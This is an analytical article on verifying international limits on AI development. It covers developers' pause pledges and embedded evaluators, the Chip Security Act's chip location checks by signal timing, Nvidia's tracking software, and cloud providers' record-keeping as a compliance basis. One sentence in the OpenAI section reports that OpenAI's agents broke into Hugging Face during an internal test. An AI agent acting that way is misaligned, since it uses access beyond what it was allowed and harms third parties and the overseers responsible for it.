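Penalties for refusing seem to work best on reluctant companies, and American chemical makers did not need them at first. Early involvement is not enough by itself, because drug makers pushed to limit inspection even though American officials consulted them throughout the negotiations. The chemical companies also had evidence from their trial inspections about which protections worked.

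An AI treaty would combine features of the biological and nuclear cases. Model weights resemble a valuable strain in that a thief needs only one copy, so developers have good reason to resist sampling. Chip time is more like uranium, because inspectors can add it up without reading the training code. But unlike with uranium, better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same amount.

The United States and Britain answered complaints about fairness by opening their own companies' facilities to inspection. Governments could do the same with data centres, even where nobody suspects a violation. They could also sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection. If they agree to limit routine inspections to a few strategic points inside declared data centres, the same agreement should give inspectors the right to look elsewhere, because companies and governments will have less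 reason to grant it later.

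## What have AI developers said about verified international limits?

AI developers have said much more about wanting limits than about who would verify them. Since the summer of 2026, the heads of most leading American developers have called for slower progress, common standards or both, but few have said whether they would let foreign inspectors into their buildings. American chemical companies, by contrast, allowed trial inspections of their plants years before they asked the Senate to accept inspections under a treaty.

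Four questions help show how strongly a statement commits the company that makes it. Does the promise depend on what others do? Does the company accept checks on its own premises? Has it spent money or engineers' time? Does it lobby for laws that match what it says?

### OpenAI's move from inspectors to standards

OpenAI made the most explicit early offer in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), which suggested that the world would probably need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee AI that far exceeds human abilities. Projects above some threshold of capability or computing would answer to this international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers released their models. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the requirements such an agency might later impose. OpenAI was accepting inspection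 of its own systems in principle, but the agency did not yet exist and OpenAI did not specify the threshold.

By 2026 OpenAI mostly talked about standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that countries needed common ways to test models and assess risks, so they could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). The same week, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards (Reuters, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, 2026).

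On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold.

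Inspectors need standards to measure against, but someone would still have to confirm that the model a company tested was its most capable one and that the company was not training another elsewhere. The 2023 proposal gave that job to an international authority, whereas the later proposals focus on what to measure.

OpenAI also says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Pausing alone is better evidence of willingness to slow down than a promise to stop if everyone else does. However, this account comes from OpenAI itself, and the company had other reasons for caution after its agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test in July.

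### Early 2026 and the call for a coalition

When asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the same meeting that he would welcome more time but that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, Amodei put more faith in denying chips to authoritarian countries, so that democracies could go slightly slower without losing their lead.

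On 17 June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended a private lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) describes them as calling for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI. A person familiar with the meeting told CNBC that Anthropic's Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China. The remarks by OpenAI's Altman, which the company gave to reporters, sounded broader. He asked for an international forum to agree on testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks.

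A coalition of this kind could check its own members, but it could not tell the United States or China whether the other was keeping its promises, which is the main purpose of treaty verification. The timing was also awkward because Anthropic had argued less than two weeks earlier that a meaningful pause would need developers in several countries.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more. On this view, keeping chips from China gives democracies time to be cautious. It could also make China less willing to admit inspectors, or give it a reason to bargain if access to chips were the reward. The earlier treaties offer some support for the second possibility, because the threat of losing trade helped get reluctant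 companies and countries to accept inspection.

### What Anthropic said it would do if others stopped

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, contains the most detailed statement any of these companies has made about verification. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI is taking over the work of developing AI. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. If the trend continues, AI systems might eventually design and train their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

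Favaro and Clark would like the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Developers would need systems to confirm that others around the world had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. "If such systems existed, we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," they write, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

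The word "expect" makes the sentence a forecast rather than a promise, and the forecast applies only if somebody builds the verification systems and Anthropic's competitors stop. According to the same document, a credible pause would also need an agreed trigger, agreed conditions for ending it and somebody to settle disputes. The document does not propose any of these.

They also doubt that anyone could detect violations, let alone verify compliance. They argue that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that the equipment has many ordinary uses, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. This is only partly right, because satellites can find data centres as large as the ones frontier developers use, though it is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing.

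Research would be even harder to detect, because it can take so little computing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing, which would buy 9,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour for an H100. A verifier who had accounted for 99% of a month's chip time at a 10,000-chip site could still miss eight projects of that size.

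The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans chose the problem and the scoring method. Even so, a pause that covered research as well as large training runs would probably need auditors inside the companies, because counting chips would not be enough.

### What followed the June paper

Anthropic promised that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would work with others to build the systems a pause would need. It also promised to organise discussions with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other developers, and to publish the results.

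In September, Amodei (2026) took a more concrete step in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to admit "embedded evaluators". These are outsiders, for example from the testing organisation METR, who have continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company is following its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had begun work by November.

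This arrangement burdens Anthropic much more than the June pledge, because it applies regardless of what competitors do and lets outsiders see secrets that could leak. It is still easier to accept than treaty inspection, because Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily and METR does not report to a rival government. Anthropic also cannot promise inspectors access to most of the chips it uses, because it rents them.

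Amodei's later statements make the June pledge harder to interpret. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. But Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that in early December Amodei said he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement would last and preferred measures such as national regulation and chip export controls.

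If China verifiably stopped, Amodei would no longer need to worry about authoritarian states getting ahead. But a pause would delay the benefits of AI, and he would presumably still believe Anthropic could build it safely. A negotiator could reasonably ask him whether Anthropic still expects to stop if everyone else does.

### How a sincere pledge can cost nothing

A company that promises to pause if all its rivals verifiably do so gives up nothing until they stop. The promise may be sincere, because in the assurance game, waiting for proof is a sensible strategy even for a company that badly wants to slow down. But a company that never wants to slow down can make the same promise if it thinks its rivals will never meet the condition.

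Suppose two developers make this promise, and the condition has a one in a thousand chance of being met. (All figures here are invented.) The first developer is worried about safety and values a joint pause at $10 billion, while the second would lose $20 billion from one. On average, the promise costs the second developer only $20 million, which it could easily recover in goodwill. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.

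Suppose each developer could spend $50 million on verification technology that would raise the chance of a joint pause by two percentage points. The developer that wants the pause would gain $200 million on average, or $150 million after paying for the technology. The other would lose $400 million on average, plus the $50 million it spent, so it would pay for the technology only if the publicity were worth more than $450 million to it.

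A company's spending is therefore a better guide to its intentions than its promises, but spending can also mislead. A company could fund research that it expects to take ten years, then cite that research as a reason to wait. Lending server racks for a test next month would be more convincing. So would stating in advance what evidence it would consider sufficient, because the company would then find it harder to reject that evidence later.

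### Anthropic's earlier promise to pause alone

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. The new version of the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it tied delays much more closely to whether Anthropic was in the lead and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

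Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. In June, Favaro and Clark similarly wrote that one developer could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was leading.

That may well be true, but it was also true in 2023. Anthropic may have dropped the promise because keeping it might have become expensive. If so, governments should expect it to drop a promise to accept inspectors for the same reason. In the company's defence, it changed the policy openly, and the old promise was weaker than it sounded because Anthropic itself judged whether its safety measures were adequate. The embedded evaluators partly correct that weakness. A treaty would also bind Anthropic by law, so it could not withdraw from inspections just by publishing a new policy.

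### Is it a way to slow competitors down?

On 12 September 2026, Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress within hours of its publication. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, it would show that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Huamani and Chan (2026) also point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, while their proposals depend on cooperation and, to some extent, regulation.

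Anthropic has a commercial reason to favor a slowdown that applies to everyone. Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company is winning the race it wants to slow. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), one of Amodei's later proposals is a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next. Such a pause would keep the leader in front if every developer waited equally long.

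Critics also point to the company's planned stock-market listing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed to go public days before it published the June paper. The timing could support either side. Warning that AI may soon build itself makes the company's products sound powerful, but a real pause would delay the new models that investors are paying for. But investors have little reason to object to a conditional pledge to pause if they think the condition will never be met.

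Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, finds the record mixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice. Amodei also has a fair answer to the complaint that Anthropic should simply act alone, which is that some of the most useful coordination between developers is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

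Anthropic's lobbying gives Amodei a better defence against the charge that he wants a mild law in order to avoid strict ones. A company with that aim would probably ask Congress to stop states from going further. Amodei wants federal safety rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says that complying with them should not protect companies from being sued. He also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. These positions are what one would expect if Anthropic meant what it said about verification, but they don't rule out self-interest, since location checks would burden chipmakers and Chinese buyers more than Anthropic.

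### Musk, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers

Musk's endorsement consisted of quoting Amodei's essay and writing "Dario is right". His record gives reason to doubt that this is a commitment. In March 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a public and verifiable six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and that same month he incorporated xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI has also gone to court in California to avoid publishing high-level information about its training data, so it would probably resist inspectors who wanted to read its logs.

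Microsoft's leaders joined the calls for limits at the end of November. Microsoft runs some of the data centres that OpenAI uses, so a statement about access to its data centres would be more useful for verification. Google could help by making a similar statement. Hassabis called Amodei's essay "the right path forward" and said the details needed work. Access to Google's own data centres is one of the most important details.

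Meta's Alexandr Wang attended the lunch in Évian, but his attendance does not show that Meta agreed with the proposal. Meta had earlier joined 15 other companies, including Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, in agreeing to set limits on severe risks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, but it could still require little of a company, because each company set its own limits and no inspector had a right to check compliance.

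Zhipu's signature is one of the few pieces of direct evidence about Chinese developers. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, but that was an American journalist's assessment. A Chinese company could hardly offer access to foreign inspectors before its government allowed them, so a lack of public offers would be little evidence of what the company would accept. American companies have less excuse for being vague because they can speak more freely.

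| Statement | Depends on others? | Accepts checks on itself? | Money or engineering? | Does lobbying match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's international inspectorate (2023) | Yes, on governments creating it | Yes, in principle | Suggested voluntary first steps | Partly: by 2026 it was emphasising standards |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence (2026) | Partly: it wants shared rules but says it has also paused alone | Unclear who would check | Yes, a pause in training, by its own account | Yes, on standards |
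| Anthropic's pledge to pause if others do (June 2026) | Yes, entirely | Implied, since rivals would need proof | Promised work on verification | Mixed: supports chip checks, but also a coalition without China |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (September 2026) | No | Yes, by independent evaluators | Yes, they have started work | Yes: it wants the law to require them at rivals too |
| Google DeepMind's support for slowing down (2026) | Yes, in January | No offer in Hassabis's September post | None mentioned in that post | Partly: it joined the call for a coalition |
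| Musk's endorsement (September 2026) | No terms given | No offer | None mentioned | No: xAI has fought a much milder disclosure law |
| Seoul commitments by Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu and others (2024) | No | Mostly self-assessment | Testing, which varies by company | Varies by company |

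## Why did chipmakers oppose mandatory location checks and then build their own?

AI developers have mostly discussed verification in general terms, but chipmakers have had to respond to a detailed proposal. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another forbidden destination. The bill is an export control and gives foreign inspectors no role. But verifying an AI treaty would also require knowing where the chips are, so chipmakers' response to the bill is evidence of which checks they would resist and which they would accept.

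In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, announced plans for a law requiring location checks. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he wanted a way to confirm where each chip was and, more ambitiously, to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that Google already tracked its own chips, although this is easier for a company that owns both the chips and the buildings they are in.

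Senators introduced their version of the bill on 8 May. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House version with seven cosponsors from both parties, including Foster. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export, but it left out Foster's start-up lock.

### How a signal limits a chip's distance

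Most supporters had in mind a method that times a chip's reply to a server in a known place. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has bought chips for a data centre just across the border from Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore sends one of the chips a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server receives the signed reply 6 milliseconds after sending the number. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 1,800 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost large island, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere further north in China.

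Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which would lower the limit to 600 kilometres. A careful verifier would still use the full speed of light, in case a smuggler had a faster radio link.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, possibly in southern China, or it could be in Malaysia on a congested network. Signal timing is therefore a good way to clear honest customers but a poor way to prove smuggling. That would still help the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Tim Fist, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the agency has no idea which chips abroad to investigate first.

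Supporters sometimes claim more precision than the method can easily achieve. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. On the cautious assumption above, that would require a reply within about half a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it, so the server would have to be very close. Fist expected only country-level accuracy, which is enough to show that a chip is not in China.

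### The first objections, and Nvidia's optional tool

In July 2025, seven trade associations asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to consider alternatives to mandatory location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the associations wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any law. They argued that nobody had validated the technology at global scale, and that many data centres have no internet connection over which a chip could reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the first argument a catch-22, because the industry opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt the technology. A trial with a few willing customers could have satisfied both sides.

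Nvidia made its own statement in August, days after China's internet regulator began asking it whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. Nvidia argued that hackers would find and exploit either one, and compared them to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, which damaged confidence in American equipment.

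Transformer points out that signal timing needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that the bill required neither, but Nvidia had some reason to worry. The 2025 bill directed the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, and to require any further mechanism it found appropriate. Foster's start-up lock would also have controlled whether a chip could run. Some supporters did want the kind of control Nvidia objected to, though it was not the bill's central proposal.

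The timing probably explains a lot. China had provided $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and the Trump administration had just agreed to let the company sell H20s there again. Beijing would have reacted badly to an announcement that Nvidia could locate its chips.

The industry's strongest objection is foreign distrust, because customers can avoid a product even if their fears about it are technically mistaken. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that without location checks the United States has to restrict exports to any country where smuggling is likely, and that these restrictions also push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. This reply is persuasive for Malaysia, but less so for countries that can already buy as many American chips as they like.

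In its August statement, Nvidia had also said that optional, user-controlled software features were not hardware backdoors. By December it had built such a feature. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes software that customers could choose to install and that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software relied on the chips' confidential-computing features instead of GPS, whose signals are too weak to penetrate data centres. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that it would help operators monitor the health and inventory of their chips (*Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). Nvidia later called the software Fleet Intelligence.

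### Was the bill infeasible or too expensive?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, came out against the bill on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

The association reasonably called location checks "untested." Researchers had demonstrated signal timing on H100s, but that did not show the method would withstand smugglers with billions of dollars at stake. The association's claim that the checks were "potentially infeasible" was much harder to defend, because Nvidia, its best-known member, had developed software three months earlier that did part of the checking. The association may have been thinking of smaller chip designers without Nvidia's engineers, but it did not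 say so.

Neuffer also called the security features costly. Transformer cites lower estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank whose researchers developed the signal-timing proposal. A software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million, and worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and the higher figure is roughly the price of 400 H100s. These estimates leave out the staff who would investigate slow replies and any sales lost to distrust, which could easily cost more.

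*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a Congressional Budget Office estimate, projects that the export agency would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It also finds that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which Congress counts a mandate as expensive. But that finding covers only companies that would have to provide information without needing an export licence. Because exporters already need licences, the budget office did not count the security mechanisms as a mandate, so the private-sector figure leaves out their cost.

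The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March by 42 votes to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had announced the indictment of men linked to Super Micro for allegedly smuggling servers to China.

### What the softer bill would accept

By then the committee had made the bill much more flexible. The table compares the original bill with Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version he offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

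| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification on the chip | Site audits, company attestations, timed signals or other methods that Commerce finds reliable |
| Stronger methods to study | Include checks on what chips compute and ways to alter smuggled chips | Neither of these listed |
| If Commerce finds stronger methods appropriate | It must require them | It may require them |
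| Waiver | None | Possible if the checks would unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions hold |

The wider choice of methods addresses the complaint about data centres with no internet connection, because an auditor can count the chips instead. An American company that kept continuous, secure control of its chips abroad, such as a hyperscaler running its own building in Malaysia, could certify that they were all accounted for.

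The June text also says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area), or location features that need physical changes to the hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund slightly overstates this when it says the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause limits only what this law orders, and another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Foster has since said that he intends to propose compulsory licences for operating advanced chips, so chipmakers had reason to fear that location checks would lead to stricter controls.

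In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", not random, so a company expecting the auditors could move incriminating equipment off the site before they arrived. Rehman assumes industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but the article offers no direct evidence, and legislators often soften bills to win each other's support.

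Two of the changes would make the Act less useful as preparation for a treaty. Verifying a limit on training would require knowing what chips were computing, and Congress dropped the bill's only provision for a government study of how to check this. The June text also exempts every chip in the United States, which China would presumably insist on checking first.

### The companies that wanted the mandate

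In June 2026, six firms that specialise in tracking and securing sensitive technology urged congressional leaders to pass the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) quotes their prediction that better checks would bring chipmakers more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets.

These firms could also expect to gain customers, as vendors of privacy tools did from the GDPR. One of the signatories, GeoComply, already confirms users' locations for Amazon Prime Video and the betting company FanDuel. That experience is relevant because gamblers and television viewers often lie about where they are, though few can spend as much on hiding their location as a chip smuggler can. The security firms and the chipmakers each predict a reaction from foreign buyers that favours their own business, but neither side has published good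 evidence for its prediction.

### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could do what the bill required. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

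This account comes only from Foster, who wants the bill to pass. But he knows enough about chip design that he is unlikely to have misunderstood the answer, and his account fits the software Nvidia had already built. The answer, "we can do this," is strong evidence against the claim that location checks might be infeasible, but it doesn't establish how long they would take to develop or how reliably they would work against a determined smuggler.

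If Foster is right, Nvidia let its trade association raise a technical doubt that its own engineers did not share. Treaty negotiators could guard against this by asking each large company separately, in writing, which checks it could carry out and by when. A company that had given a written answer would find it harder to let an association argue the opposite.

### Why Nvidia changed its position

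In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could prove their chips' identity and location in government audits. Three days later Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool to detect and prevent smuggling, and says he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

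Nvidia was under heavy pressure by then. News outlets had reported that chips it sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, might have reached China. Huang told the senators he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He had resigned that autumn amid the scandal, and the board had reinstated him less than two weeks before the hearing.

Nvidia also had less business left to protect in China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the company had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it still made $2.4 billion in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. The risk of offending Chinese regulators was therefore a weaker reason to keep quiet about tracking.

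The announcement came too late to stop the legislation. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed. As of 4 December the final text had not been released, so the details could still change.

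Nvidia could still influence how the Commerce Department carries out the law. If the department approved Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia could comply with a product it already had, while smaller chip designers would need to build or buy one. Nvidia's opposition to the mandate is consistent with building its own tool, because the mandate would be written by others and apply to all its foreign customers, whereas Nvidia chose the method and the customers for its own version. It may also have become more worried about smuggling, as Huang said.

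### What changes when the seller runs the check

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 to China in 2024. The new requirement will increase coverage, and foreign neoclouds are a sensible place to start because intermediaries outside the United States have been central to smuggling. But Nvidia decides which customers to include, and strict criteria could reduce its sales. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

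Seller-run checks also affect who sees the data. Nvidia says its tool lets customers verify their chips for audits, which suggests that the government would see the results mainly when it asked. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could keep its own record of where every exported chip was and who was using it. It could also require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. Such reports matter because a smuggled chip would probably stop replying, and a missing reply is useful only if somebody has to investigate it.

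Customers would probably prefer Nvidia's arrangement because they would disclose less. The government's record would be more useful for enforcement, and Rehman points out that it could also help verify a later treaty. But the June text makes the record optional.

Outside testing is harder to arrange when the seller owns the software. In August 2025 Nvidia said that product security required "independent validation", but its announcement of the new requirement for Fleet Intelligence did not mention outside testers. The June text would have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of defeating each method. A better arrangement would give an outside team some chips and a budget, ask them to make a chip in one country appear to be in another, and publish the results after Nvidia had fixed the flaws.

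Letting the chipmaker run the location check is probably cheapest, since Nvidia already controls the software and knows its customers. It can spread the cost over millions of chips, whereas independent firms such as GeoComply would charge for every customer or site. But a neocloud that bought from several chipmakers might have to run a separate tool for each, and taxpayers would still pay for officials to audit the results.

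Under a treaty, China would have little reason to believe a location report from software that an American company wrote and can update, and the United States would feel the same about Huawei's. Each government could instead run its own servers in nearby neutral countries and time the chips' replies itself. It would then not need the seller's report, but it would still have to trust the secret keys inside the chips. A chip designer that had kept copies of those keys could help its government cheat by placing a computer near the server to sign replies for chips that were somewhere else.

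## Why do cloud providers offer their own systems as the basis for compliance?

Cloud companies have a better idea of what a chip is doing than a government that knows only its location. They charge for computing time, so they record who used which machines and for how long. They can also stop a customer's work by closing its account. A few hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, so a regulator could reach much of the industry through them.

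Some cloud companies have encouraged regulators to base compliance on the providers' own systems. A rule that relies on records a provider already keeps costs it little and may spare it on-site inspections. It may also bring in customers who need an approved place to train their models. But the same companies objected strongly when a rule threatened to send customers elsewhere.

### The academic case for using the cloud

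Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compare cloud companies with banks, which have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In their scheme, a provider would protect models from theft, keep records of how customers use its chips, verify what customers tell regulators, and restrict access to computing for those who break the rules.

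If a developer says it is training several small models, none large enough to report, the provider can check that claim against how the chips are behaving. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, whereas answering users takes an amount of computation that rises and falls with demand. If the pattern looks like one large run, the provider asks the developer to explain it and can refer the case to the regulator. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably use data they mostly already have to distinguish large training runs from other work and estimate the computation used.

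A cloud provider cannot tell what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. It can close an account, but it cannot pick out and block one model. Provider records would therefore be much more useful for a treaty that limits the size of training runs than for one that requires safety tests.

The paper's main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order gave cloud companies duties concerning their foreign customers, and Heim's team wanted the government to extend those duties to American customers. Since President Trump revoked the order, the idea has survived mostly in export controls, which require cloud companies to find out whether their customers are Chinese. Those checks require some of the same record-keeping, but they do not reveal what American developers are training.

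### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Microsoft had proposed something similar a year before the academics did, in its May 2023 policy blueprint, *Governing AI*. It supported licences for developing and deploying the most capable models, and argued that regulators could enforce these licences only if they also licensed the data centres. To qualify, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and perhaps for compliance with export controls.

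Microsoft also used the banking comparison, but added a requirement for developers. They would have to "know the cloud", meaning that they could use only licensed data centres. The operator would have to know its customers, at least for sensitive uses, and might report any computing that looked like a large training run.

A demanding standard would have suited Microsoft well. It had already built a facility in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips for OpenAI's exclusive use, so it was better placed than almost anyone to comply. It also offered to help governments define which models needed a licence and what a licensee had to do. Those details determine how many competitors a company has, which is why people usually worry about rules that raise rivals' costs.

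Microsoft did try to answer this worry in its blueprint, writing that developers should have several vendors to choose from and could build their own licensed facilities. These are real concessions, though their value depends on the price of a licence and how long it takes to get one. Microsoft was also volunteering for regulation that nobody had yet imposed on it, and governments could hardly have written the technical requirements without help from companies that ran such facilities.

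### The fight over know-your-customer rules

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, proposed know-your-customer rules that cloud companies liked much less. Under *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have had to report any transaction that could help a foreigner train a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained.

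The Commerce Department's proposal to require identity checks on cloud customers drew nearly 500 comments (Friedman, 2024, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). Amazon's cloud division argued that the checks would be ineffective and could drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft wanted targeted checks and asked the government to drop what it called "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

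Several trade associations made the broadest objection, arguing in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that identifying customers would do little for national security and that reporting large AI models would undermine trust in American clouds. CCIA's members include Google and Amazon, but a joint letter is only a rough guide to what Google itself wanted.

BSA, a software trade association to which Microsoft belongs, was more accommodating. It suggested limiting the AI reports to foreign customers whose computing reached a set, very high threshold, such as 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach that figure, and at $2 an hour the chips would cost about $140 million. The threshold would have exempted nearly every customer, but it would also have missed any run between 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the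 strictest draft treaty, and 10^26.

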